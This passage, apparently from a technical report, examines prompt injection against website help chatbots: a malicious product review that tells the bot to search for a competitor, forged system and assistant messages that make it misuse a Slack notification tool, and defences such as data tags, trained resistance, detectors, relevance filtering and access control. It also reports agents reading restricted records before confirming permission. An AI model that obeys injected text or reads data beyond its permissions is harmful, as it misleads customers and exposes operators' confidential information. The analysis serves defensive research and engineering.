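To see how often this happens on real sites, Kaya and colleagues randomly picked 100 online shops with working chatbots from the most popular plugin. Forty-one let customers write reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. Without planting any text, the researchers asked those 36 chatbots up to five questions each, such as why a named customer had complained about a product. Thirteen answered with details from the reviews, probably an undercount because several others declined to discuss individual customers. The audit measured whether reviews reached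 the chatbots, and it found no shop where someone had used a review to attack the chatbot.

What happens to a scraped review then depends on the plugin.

| Role the plugin gives to retrieved text | Plugins |
|---|---|
| System | 7 |
| Assistant | 4 |
| User | 3 |
| Tool | 1 |

The plugin in the last row uses OpenAI's own document search. The seven in the first row include the two most popular plugins, which ran on about 6,400 of the sites in August 2024. The researchers could read the role in OpenAI's logs for plugins that use the site owner's OpenAI account. For most of the commercial services, they inferred it by questioning the chatbot about five products and taking the most common answer, so those entries are less certain. If the printer company used one of the seven, a customer's forum post would reach the model with the operator's authority.

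### One malicious review in five places

Kaya and colleagues then measured how much the placement matters. They built a simulated shop from 35 product pages from a real water bottle seller and added a malicious review to one page. When an innocent customer asked about that product, the search returned the review with the rest of the passage. The review contained an instruction for the chatbot to search the web for a competitor's brand and show the results. They counted the attack as successful if the chatbot ran that search and passed on the links.

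They tried this on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with three system prompts modelled on the ones they had collected. The basic prompt set few limits. The strict prompt told the chatbot not to perform tasks unrelated to its role, and a third version added an explicit ban on coding. The program put the passage in one of five places, either bare or wrapped in tags that marked it as data, and the researchers ran every combination ten times. These are the average success rates for the first two prompts:

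| Where the passage went | Basic, no tags | Strict, no tags | Basic, tags | Strict, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the system prompt | 41% | 35% | 39% | 30% |
| Separate system message | 38% | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| Assistant message | 15% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| User message | 31% | 38% | 24% | 31% |
| Tool message | 13% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

The third prompt gave similar results, as expected, since the attack is unrelated to coding. Only OpenAI's models accept a separate system message, so the second row covers five models and the others cover eleven. For the same five models, 8%, 6%, 4% and 0% of attacks succeeded through the tool message, so it was the safest place in every case. Kaya and colleagues report an advantage of up to five times, and the widest gap in the table, 38% against 6%, is slightly larger.

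The attack succeeded from user messages often enough to cast doubt on OpenAI's advice to pass untrusted text through them. Without tags, it worked on OpenAI's models in 28 to 36% of trials from a user message and in 6 to 12% from a tool message. Tags helped OpenAI's models most, but they made Gemini 2.5 Flash more vulnerable when the review was in an assistant message. It never followed the review without tags, but did so in 8 or 9 of every 10 trials with them.

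Even with a strict prompt and the tool role, about 5 to 10% of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models. With tags added as well, attacks succeeded in ten of 110 trials, seven with Gemini 2.5 Pro and three with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other nine models never followed the review.

Some of the more capable models did worst when the review was placed at the end of the system prompt. With the basic prompt and no tags, o4-mini followed the review in all ten trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in nine, while GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. Kaya and colleagues attribute this to the stronger models being better at following additional instructions in a system prompt. They didn't test this explanation separately, but it fits the results when the same review arrived in a tool message, where Claude Sonnet 4 followed it once and o4-mini never did. These models had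 apparently learned to treat the two roles differently, so the plugin's mistake of putting the review in the system prompt helped the attacker. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the larger GPT-4o also never followed the review from the end of the system prompt.

The percentages won't apply to other bots. The study tested models from 2024 and 2025 in one simulated shop, with only ten runs per combination. An attack that works a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing in all ten runs, so a single zero in the results proves little. Kaya and colleagues also drafted just five versions of the text for each goal and kept the one that did best on some of the models, rather than looking for the strongest possible attack. The comparison between placements is more reliable than any single rate because it keeps the review and the models the same and uses many more trials.

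### Why strict system prompts didn't protect the tools

In a second set of experiments, the attacker was a visitor who talked to the chatbot directly, sending ordinary user messages or forging messages in the other roles. One goal was to get free programming help from a chatbot meant to sell water bottles. Another was to misuse a tool that posts notifications in the company's Slack workspace. The operator had configured the tool to report certain topics in one channel, but the attacker wanted it to post a link in a channel the whole company reads.

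| Role of the attacker's text | Coding: basic prompt | Coding: strict | Coding: strict with ban | Tool: basic prompt | Tool: strict | Tool: strict with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System (OpenAI only) | 98% | 62% | 24% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Assistant | 59% | 38% | 15% | 48% | 67% | 71% |
| User | 10% | 0% | 0% | 37% | 38% | 37% |

Stricter prompts sharply reduced the off-task answers but did not reduce misuse of the notification tool, probably because they prohibited tasks outside the chatbot's role, and posting notifications was part of that role. Only the channel and content of the notifications were wrong. The rules for these were in a separate block of tool instructions, which was the same under all three prompts and described correct use without forbidding changes. Kaya and colleagues conclude that protecting the system prompt and protecting the tool instructions are largely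 separate tasks. The malicious review exploited a similar weakness, since searching the web was also part of the chatbot's role.

The models were also vulnerable to different attacks. All three Gemini models misused the notification tool in nearly every trial, even when the request came in an ordinary user message. OpenAI's models almost never did so in response to user messages, but they were much easier to manipulate through forged system messages. A model chosen for its resistance to one attack may therefore be weak against another.

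A system prompt that confines the printer company's bot to printers would probably stop it from writing a stranger's homework, but not from ordering the wrong parts. More websites are taking on this risk. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April Kaya and colleagues found 144 of its chatbots using them. Forty-two had tools made by the site's own developers. The researchers couldn't examine how these worked, but leaked descriptions suggested functions such as order lookups and password recovery.

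### Two defences and the vendors' answers

Kaya and colleagues built two inexpensive defences that plugin makers could add. The first, UGCBuster, separates user-generated content (UGC), such as reviews and comments, from the website owner's text. This content usually sits in its own containers in a page's code, so the program groups text by its place in the code, and a language model looks for signs such as usernames, dates and question-and-answer threads. UGCBuster then lists the containers it has identified, which the owner can leave out of the knowledge base or review by hand.

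UGCBuster found the right containers on three pages from each of ten real shops, with one false alarm, at about $0.05 per page. That would make it much easier to index a shop's product descriptions without its reviews. It would help the printer company less, because its forum is entirely visitors' text and its wiki has employees' notes that contain customers' words.

In the second defence, a language model rewrites the tool instructions to add explicit prohibitions, for example against using any channel except the configured one or changing a tool call to follow a request in some text. When the researchers repeated their experiments with the rewritten instructions, attack success fell by 40 to 75%. With a cut of that size, an attack that had succeeded 70% of the time would still succeed about 18% to 42% of the time. The new rules are also only more text in the context, and the conference's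 reviewers noted that the researchers had not tested either defence against an attacker who adapts to it.

A plugin can prevent forged conversations more dependably, by keeping the history on its own server or adding a digital signature that a visitor can't fake. Kaya and colleagues reported the forgery flaw to the eight affected vendors in October 2024, and four replied within three days. By December, the maker of the most popular plugin had moved the history to its server and introduced stricter prompt templates, but its tool instructions remained weak. The second most popular plugin stayed vulnerable. Its maker said some customers' workflows depend on changing messages, and the plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forgery. The other vendors either didn't respond or hadn't fixed the flaw when the study appeared.

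The researchers also told the makers of the two most popular plugins about the risk from scraped reviews, and neither took steps against it. Website owners therefore have to find out for themselves which role their chatbot gives to retrieved text, and most plugins' dashboards don't show which passages it retrieved. An owner whose plugin uses their own OpenAI account can look up the role in OpenAI's request logs. Customers of a commercial chatbot service usually can't access those logs and have to ask the vendor.

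## Training models and filtering text to resist injected instructions

Even when Kaya and colleagues put the malicious review in a tool message under a strict system prompt, about 5 to 10% of attacks succeeded. Three kinds of defence are meant to lower that rate. The bot's program can mark retrieved text as data, the model's developer can train it to ignore instructions in such text, or a separate detector can screen the passages or the reply. Companies often combine these defences. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft combines hardened system prompts and marking with a detector called Prompt Shields.

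### Marking retrieved text as data

Marking requires only a small change to the program that assembles the context. The program puts a tag before and after each retrieved passage, and the system prompt instructs the model to treat anything between the tags as reference material and ignore any instructions in it. In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described several versions of this method, which they called spotlighting. In one version, the program also inserts a special character between the words of a passage, so that all of it looks different from the operator's own text. David C cites this work as evidence that marking can make injection harder.

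Later tests of the simplest version were less encouraging. In *MINE*, Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026) put injected instructions, in five styles, into the texts that accompany 694 reading questions and gave them to three open-weight models. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model from 2024, followed the injected instructions in 70% of trials. Tags reduced this to 57%, while repeating the question after the retrieved text, which is just as easy, reduced it to 29%.

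Results differed greatly between styles of injected text, which the averages do not show. When the text changed the subject gradually, as people do in conversation, Llama followed it in 98% of trials without a defence and 97% with tags. Tags may work better with models trained to respect the boundary, which is the training the second family of defences aims to provide.

### Training models to ignore instructions in documents

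StruQ and SecAlign, two methods by Sizhe Chen and colleagues, are the usual starting points for training models to resist injected instructions. In StruQ, the developer reserves special tokens to separate the operator's instruction from the data, and the program deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developer then trains the model on examples where the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign uses pairs of replies to the same input, one that follows the operator's instruction and one that follows the injected instruction, and trains the model to make the first more likely relative to the second.

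Both methods distinguish only between instructions and data. The instruction hierarchy extended this distinction to several ranked roles. Developers now also use models to search for attacks that still work. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, learned through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

The operator of a help bot usually can't retrain a commercial model, but can choose one that resists injection well. The main public evidence for that choice is in system cards, the reports developers publish about a model's abilities and safety tests.

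### Results for recent models

The figures below for Anthropic's Claude models come from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, as well as from VentureBeat and the agency Digital Applied (2026). The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Gray Swan is a security company that runs its own injection tests.

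| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, very strong attacks | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
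| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agents | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol / Terra / Luna | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.77% / 3.32% / 2.94% | TechRepublic |

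Only a few of these rows can be compared. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on the same Gray Swan test with the same number of attempts, and Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in coding. The three GPT-5.6 models can also be compared with each other because they faced the same tests. OpenAI's 3.77% and Anthropic's 2.0% don't show which company's model is safer, because they come from different attacks in different settings, and one is an average over attempts while the other is for an attacker with 15 tries. The fall from 33.6% for Opus 4.5 to 2.0% for Opus 5 doesn't measure a year's progress either, since the earlier test used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong.

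The two rows for Opus 4.6 show that its resistance depends heavily on the setting. No attacks succeeded while it was coding, but most did while it was operating a graphical interface. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced the attack success rate in the graphical interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

The number of attempts matters as much, and its effect is hard to calculate in advance. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. With a retrieval bot, attempts also accumulate without further work by the attacker. If the search returns the same planted forum post for 200 customers and the model follows it 2% of the time, about four customers will get the attacker's answer.

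Zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios would also be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones.

OpenAI also measured direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 0.05% of those generated by GPT-Red succeeded. The model was therefore much more vulnerable to attacks in content that reaches it through a tool, such as an email or a web page, than to attacks in the user's own messages. A retrieval bot takes in content through tools with nearly every question.

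Newer models have continued the trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also from September, as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Opus 5.5 card also reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison when tested without Anthropic's production safeguards, and that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. A bot that takes questions from strangers needs protection against both injected instructions and malicious requests.

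In the comparison with Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had attack success rates as high as 92%. Both models date from late 2025, so that figure is a poor guide to what either company offers now.

### Screening text with a separate detector

A detector is separate from the model that answers the question. The program passes retrieved text to the detector, which returns a label or a score, and the program drops any text over a chosen threshold. The simplest detectors look for known phrases. David C advises against relying on these because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Most newer detectors are small language models trained on labelled examples.

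*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) describes nokast-secureRAG, a detector with about 0.5 billion parameters that can run on an operator's own hardware. The detector reads the question together with the retrieved text, writes a short explanation, and labels the pair as safe, suspicious or malicious. Rai included the question because the same sentence can be harmless in one context and an attack in another. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output belongs in a disk utility's manual but not in a news story.

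To get training data, Rai had a 35-billion-parameter model write 5,233 examples. A 120-billion-parameter model from a different family labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 95% of the examples, and Rai trained the detector only on those. The main test used 659 other examples on which the models agreed. Rai also tested 120 pairs of texts in which the same sentence was harmless in one text and an attack in the other.

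| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Pairs with both labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt-Guard caught nine in ten attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless text, including ordinary documentation. The share of attacks a detector catches therefore means little without its false positive rate. Printer manuals consist largely of instructions, so a detector with this many false positives would remove much of what the help bot needs.

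The comparison favours Rai's detector because the same model wrote its training and test examples, and the same attack templates recur in both. Removing the disputed examples also removed many of the ambiguous ones. Seeing the question helped less than the detector's design suggests, since with the question hidden it still caught 98.7% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless cases. The question helps mainly in ambiguous cases like the pairs.

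The detector flagged only two (0.7%) of 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, a source outside its own test data. These passages contain false claims but no instructions. The same small model caught 14.3% of them before Rai trained it. Rai regards this as a limit of what the detector was designed to do and recommends a separate check on facts. At the printer company, a forum post with a dangerous false remedy would almost certainly get through.

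A detector can also examine what the model does after reading the retrieved text. MELON, a defence that Phan and colleagues included in their comparison, runs the model a second time for each check, with the user's task hidden. If the model behaves the same way in both runs, the retrieved text probably caused the behaviour. MELON worked well against injected text meant to trigger a tool, cutting the attack success rate from 98.8% to 0.5% with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. It worked poorly for answering questions from documents, where Llama 3.1 70B got 30% right with MELON and 39% with no defence.

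### False alarms when attacks are rare

Test sets like Rai's contain about as many attacks as harmless cases, but a real knowledge base contains very few attacks. If 1 passage in 10,000 is malicious, a detector that catches every malicious passage but also flags 1% of harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each true one. In a million passages, it would flag all 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones.

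In general, if $p$ is the share of passages that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of harmless passages that it flags, the probability that a flagged passage is malicious is

$$P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

With the numbers above, this is about 1%. Catching more attacks can't improve it, since $r$ is already at its maximum. To get one false alarm per true alarm, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower. Rai's detector classifies all the text for a question at once, so its 2.6% false-alarm rate is per question. If 1 question in 10,000 involved malicious text, it would raise about 260 false alarms for each true alarm.

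Attacks may be even rarer. Khodayari and colleagues, whom Rai cites, searched the web and found injections on about 11,700 pages, or roughly 1 in 100,000 of the addresses searched. Their search will have missed unusual phrasings, and the rate could be far higher on a forum under deliberate attack than on the web as a whole.

Whether this makes a detector useless depends on what the program does with an alarm. A support team could not review 100 harmless passages to find each malicious one. Silently dropping flagged passages is more practical. If the search returns five harmless passages and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the bot loses at least one passage in about 5% of answers. This often does no harm because the other passages contain the same information. Refusing to answer whenever the detector raises an alarm would turn away that same 5% of customers.

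False alarms aren't spread evenly, however. A detector that mistakes the reset instructions for an attack will probably do so every time, leaving the bot unable to explain a reset. The printer company can find such cases by running the detector over its manuals before launch. It can then exempt pages that its staff wrote and that contain no outsiders' text.

### Choosing relevant text instead of looking for attacks

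Phan and colleagues' own defence, MINE, keeps only the sentences most relevant to the question rather than trying to recognise attacks. This relies on the assumption that an injected instruction usually concerns something else.

The program first splits the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters, each made of one or more whole sentences, and turns each span into a vector of length 1. It then looks for a set of spans whose average resembles the question and whose members resemble each other. With $q$ for the question's vector, $s_i$ for the spans in a set $S$, and $c$ for their average scaled to length 1, the score of a set is

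$$-\frac{1}{2}\ln\left(1-\mathrm{sim}(q,c)^2\right)-\frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert s_i-c\rVert^2$$

The first term uses a simplifying statistical assumption to estimate the mutual information between question and text, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It rises steeply as the similarity approaches 1. The second term penalizes spread, and Phan and colleagues set its weight, $\alpha$, to 0.4.

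The simplified vectors from the earlier search example show the effect. The question was about losing the network after an update. Treating each passage as one span and scaling the vectors to length 1 gives these scores for two possible pairs:

| Pair of passages | Similarity to question | First term | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post on the fault, manual page on networks | 0.98 | 1.72 | 0.21 | 1.64 |
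| Forum post on the fault, wiki note on paper jams | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

MINE starts by giving every span an equal weight, then adjusts all the weights in 20 small steps, each towards a higher score. It keeps the five spans with the highest weights from a short text, or 40 from a long one, and puts the most relevant first. Scoring every possible set would take too long, because 40 spans form more than a trillion sets.

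Phan and colleagues tested MINE on the 694 questions with their original short texts and again with texts averaging 4,032 words, which they had another model write around the sentence containing the answer. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over the five styles of injection:

| Defence | Short texts: attack success | Short texts: correct answers | Long texts: attack success | Long texts: correct answers |
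|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 39.4% | 75.5% | 29.9% |
| Spotlighting (tags) | 56.6% | 45.2% | 58.0% | 41.2% |
| Question repeated | 29.4% | 68.2% | 25.5% | 69.9% |
| INDIRECT-PIA | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| MINE | 0.6% | 91.9% | 0.4% | 89.3% |

INDIRECT-PIA is a trained detector that also removes the injected text. It stopped every attack, but when the attack used the conversational style, the model could answer only 4% of the short-text questions. An attacker who wanted to stop a bot from answering questions on some subject would therefore largely succeed. MINE barely reduced accuracy on short texts without injections, where the model answered 92.2% of questions correctly with it and 92.5% without it.

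Much of the protection comes from the simpler step of ranking the spans by similarity to the question and keeping the top five. When Phan and colleagues used only this step, the attack success rate on short texts was 7.6%, and 84.3% of answers were correct. The full method improves on both figures, though they chose $\alpha$ using the same short-text questions, which may slightly overstate the improvement.

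Defences often do worse against attackers who adapt to them. When the attacker knew MINE's method and settings, the attack success rate rose to 4.8% on short texts and 23.2% on long ones, and correct answers on long texts fell to 65.1%. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack. That seems fair for long texts, where 39.8% of attacks succeeded when the defence was repeating the question. The gap was smaller on short texts, where repeating the question still gave 80.0% correct answers and 16.3% of attacks succeeded.

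MINE may suit a help bot less well than these figures suggest. Each test question has its answer in a single sentence, but fixing a printer can take several steps, some of which may share few words or ideas with the customer's question. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that splitting text at sentence boundaries also works poorly for tables and code. MINE would also keep false information that is highly relevant, such as a forum post with a wrong remedy for the customer's exact problem.

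Xu and colleagues count 42 papers whose main attack plants content in the knowledge base, but only four whose main defence protects it. Many of the defences that act after text has been planted rely on that text looking unusual or standing apart from genuine text, but newer attacks produce fluent text that fits the collection.

### Lower rates without a guarantee

David C wrote in a December 2025 post that there was a good chance prompt injection would "never be properly mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. David C recommended distrusting any product whose maker claims it can "stop" the attack and preferring suppliers who understand how their products reduce the risk. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's article on Opus 5.

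The 2026 results improve the practical outlook but don't contradict this. Fable 5's attack success rate in coding was about a fifth of Opus 4.8's, and Opus 5 cut the Gray Swan rate by more than half. But low attack rates don't provide the guarantee that parameterised queries do. Tests of a language model cover only the attacks the testers tried, so they can't establish that the next attack will fail.

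How much the difference matters depends on what the bot can do. A company might accept one manipulated answer in several thousand if staff read the thread and can correct it, but not if each one could expose a hospital's name or order a pallet of spare parts. David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Designers who still want to use one can assume that injected instructions will sometimes succeed and restrict what the bot can do when that happens.

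## Which documents the bot may read, and for whom

A model can't repeat a document that never enters its context, even if an attacker injects an instruction to do so. Controlling what enters the context therefore limits the damage from a successful attack and also prevents disclosures that involve no attack.

### How an ordinary question exposes a restricted document

Most document systems keep an access control list (ACL) for each document, which records who may read it. When an employee opens a wiki page, the wiki checks the employee's account against the page's ACL. The help bot skips this check. Its indexing program needs an account that can read every page worth indexing, and the program copies the text into a database that doesn't store the wiki's permissions.

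Microsoft (2026) describes this problem in SharePoint, its product for sharing documents within an organisation. SharePoint files can inherit permissions from the site or folder they are in, but search indexes and retrieval programs don't apply those permissions unless a developer carries them over. A common mistake is to give an application the right to read every site in the organisation.

Suppose the printer company hires a repair contractor who may read the wiki's list of known faults but not its notes on individual customers. The contractor asks the bot where the network fault has occurred since the update, and the best match is the note that names the hospital. The bot's account may read that note, so the reply names the hospital. An injection detector would have found nothing to flag, because the contractor asked in good faith and nobody planted any text. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues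 (2025), in *Position*, cite a 2024 news report that customers of Microsoft's Copilot had found it could let them read personnel documents and their chief executive's emails.

### Three designs for the search

In the earlier search example, a forum post about losing the network after an update scored 0.96 and a manual page scored 0.80. Suppose the hospital note scores 0.90, the search keeps two passages, and the person asking is a customer who isn't allowed to read the wiki. The result depends on when the program checks permissions.

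| Design | The search returns | The model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared index, no checks | Forum post, hospital note | Forum post, hospital note |
| Filter after retrieval | Forum post, hospital note | Forum post |
| Check inside the database query | Forum post, manual page | Forum post, manual page |

Without access checks, the program ranks all the passages and passes on the best ones. Arceo and Narsing tested this design in *Securing the Agent* (2026), using a system shared by several client organisations, or tenants. One tenant's data leaked to another in 98 to 100% of their probes.

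To filter after retrieval, the program runs the same search, checks the asker's rights to each passage it finds, and drops those the asker may not read. The company can keep these rights in a separate service such as OpenFGA, which works with any vector database. The filter protects the hospital note, but the customer doesn't get the manual page, because the note took its place in the top two results. The operator can have the search fetch extra passages to replace any that the filter drops, but can't know in advance how many it will need.

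In the third design, the program includes the asker's identity in the database query, and the database returns only passages that the asker may read. The hospital note never leaves the database, and the manual page takes second place. (Some fast vector indexes search first and apply the conditions afterwards, still inside the database. They can return too few passages, but not forbidden ones.)

The programmer can write the permission condition into each query or attach it to the table as a row-level security policy, which the database applies to every query from an ordinary account. The policy is safer because it applies even if the programmer forgets the condition when writing a new query. But it works only if the database can identify who is asking and the bot's account is subject to the policy. One agent was given a key to the database service Supabase that bypassed such policies.

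### What the published leakage figures measured

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 papers on protecting RAG systems and concluded that checking permissions late is far riskier than checking them early. In support, they cite one finding that filtering after retrieval still exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries, and another that row-level security cut leakage from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. These figures come from different papers and measure different things, so they don't compare the two designs on the same test.

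Liu and colleagues credit the 86.1% to *Authorization-First Retrieval*, a 2026 paper by Rohith Namboothiri. Their description leaves open whether the unauthorised text reached the model or only the program that does the filtering. If the figure counts questions for which the search fetched at least one forbidden passage, it could be high even with a perfect filter. For example, if a third of all passages were off limits and the search picked five regardless of permissions, the chance of at least one forbidden passage would be

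$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.87$$

A working filter would then remove all of them before the model read anything. Fetching them is still a risk because the text may end up in a log or pass through a reranker, but 86.1% is not the share of replies that disclosed a secret. Namboothiri argues that permissions should determine which passages the search considers.

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) compared two ways of searching a collection of 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. The first searched the vectors, looked up each document's details in a separate table and merged the results in application code. The second did everything in a single query to PostgreSQL, a widely used database. When the researchers simulated bugs in the application's filter, the first leaked another tenant's data in two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and the second never did.

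The 0.2% therefore depends on how often the simulated bugs occurred, and it doesn't estimate how often real filters fail. A difference of two queries in 1,000 could also easily be chance. The case for checking permissions inside the database rests on the design, which leaves no separate filter to go wrong. But the query that Budigi and Sirigiri print has its permission conditions written into it, and a programmer could leave them out of the next one. Liu and colleagues call the result "row-level security", which suggests a stronger safeguard than that query contains.

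Early checking didn't slow the search in this benchmark. With conditions on tenant and category, a single query typically took 0.46 milliseconds, compared with 1.77 milliseconds for the separate steps.

### Letting a model decide who may see what

ACLs take work to maintain, so some developers have tried giving a language model a description of each role and letting it decide what that role may read. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, tested a system that makes this decision twice, once on the question and once on the finished answer. It also adds the asker's role to the search and checks the answer against the retrieved text. Because there was no public collection of restricted company documents, they used 603 spells from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, each open only to certain kinds of character. The correct response was to refuse 261 of the 389 test questions and answer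 the other 128.

ARBITER handled 85% of the questions correctly with the best of four small open-weight models. An ordinary filter that compared the asker's role with each spell's labels handled 91% correctly with the same model writing the answers. Refusing every question would have scored 67%.

The gap of six percentage points understates the difference in security. The precision and recall in the paper imply that ARBITER let through about 9% of the forbidden requests and the ordinary filter about 2%. Both wrongly refused about a quarter of the permitted ones. Some of the ordinary filter's leaks happened because the answering model had already learned the spells in training, which is unlikely to happen with the contents of a private wiki. Lorenzo and colleagues accept that ARBITER's errors may rule it out where access control has to be absolute.

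Newer models are better at this but still make mistakes. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents confirm they have permission before reading restricted records. On 12 tasks of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra read records too early about 14% of the time without a checklist and never with one. With so few tasks, the improvement was not statistically significant.

A database can make the same decision without guessing. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission checks should be deterministic and run outside the model, though a model can help people write and review the rules. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) takes the same position on bots that query business databases, and separates three checks: whether the user may access the customer or product in the question, whether their role covers that area of the business, and which fields the program must hide. The last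 check would let the contractor see that the network fault had occurred at a customer's site, but not which customer's.

### Checking everyone who will read the reply

The designs so far check only the asker's permissions, which is enough if the bot answers privately. In a thread, an employee's honest question can still reveal the hospital's name to a customer, because these designs don't check what other readers of the reply are allowed to see.

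Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, propose participant-aware access control, under which a reply may draw only on documents that everyone involved may read. If $R(u)$ is the set of documents that person $u$ may read and $P$ is the set of people who can read the reply, including the asker, the permitted documents are the intersection

$$D(P)=\bigcap_{u\in P}R(u)$$

Suppose an employee, the repair contractor and a customer are in one of the printer company's threads, and five documents bear on the question.

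| Document | Employee | Contractor | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer manual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Forum post | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wiki note on the network fault | Yes | Yes | No |
| Wiki note naming the hospital | Yes | No | No |
| This customer's support ticket | Yes | No | Yes |

The bot may use only the documents whose rows have three yeses, the manual and the forum post, no matter which of the three people asks. The program has to apply this rule before it assembles the context, because once the model has read the hospital note, its reply could reflect what the note says.

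The set $P$ also has to include people who can read the thread without taking part. For shared documents, Bhatt and colleagues require a check on everyone with read access. In a thread that any customer can open, the bot may therefore use only public material. If people who join later can see old messages, the company has to count them as readers from the start.

### How much usefulness the rule costs

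The example shows how quickly the bot loses material as people join.

| Who can read the reply | Documents the bot may use |
|---|---|
| Employee only | All five |
| Employee and contractor | Manual, forum post, fault note |
| Employee and customer | Manual, forum post, customer's ticket |
| All three | Manual, forum post |

If the only reliable fix is in the wiki's fault note, the bot can give it to the employee and the contractor, but not once the customer joins the conversation. Adding the contractor to the customer's conversation also stops the bot from reading the customer's own ticket, so it can no longer look up which printer the customer owns.

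If the bot uses only pages that every reader can open, large groups could lose access to most of a wiki through it. If each of ten readers could open a random 90% of the pages, only about 35% ($0.9^{10}$) would be open to all ten. Real permissions usually follow teams, so ten people from the same team might lose almost nothing, while adding one outsider could make the whole wiki unavailable to the bot.

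The rule protects confidentiality, but it can make false answers more likely. In the mixed thread, the bot can no longer use the wiki notes written by staff, but it can still use the forum post, which any stranger could have written. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* found that planted text was easier to retrieve when the competing documents were weaker, and the rule may remove the strongest competitors. A company that adopts the rule therefore has more reason to keep unreviewed forum posts out of the index.

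When a question calls for both permitted and forbidden material, *Beyond Document Retrieval* gives the bot three options: refuse, answer from the permitted part and explain that the answer is incomplete, or ask the user to narrow the question. The explanation needs careful wording, because telling a customer that the bot has withheld a note about a hospital reveals that the note exists. For the same reason, a bot that lists possible matches and asks which one the user meant should check permissions before showing the list.

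Bhatt and colleagues allow an exception: the assistant may use a document that the recipient can't read if a person reviews the draft before it goes out and the owner of the information explicitly agrees. A bot that posts without review has to leave the document out. The printer company could have the bot send the fuller answer privately to the employee, who then decides what to pass on. It could also publish the fault note without the hospital's name, which would make the fix available in every thread.

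### Wrong labels and leftover copies

A permission check can give the wrong result if a document's permission labels are wrong or missing. An employee may mark a confidential page as public, or the indexing program may fail to copy a page's access control list. If someone pastes a restricted hospital note into a page that contractors can open, the copy takes on that page's wider permissions.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of bad labels in their own test system, with four open-weight models. They compared accurate labels with versions in which an eighth of the restricted documents had a missing or wrong label. They scored answers to ordinary questions by word overlap with a reference answer, with a score of 1 for a perfect match.

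| State of the labels | Restricted documents that got through | Answer score across the models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0% | 0.250–0.369 |
| Missing, document admitted | 12.5% | 0.252–0.369 |
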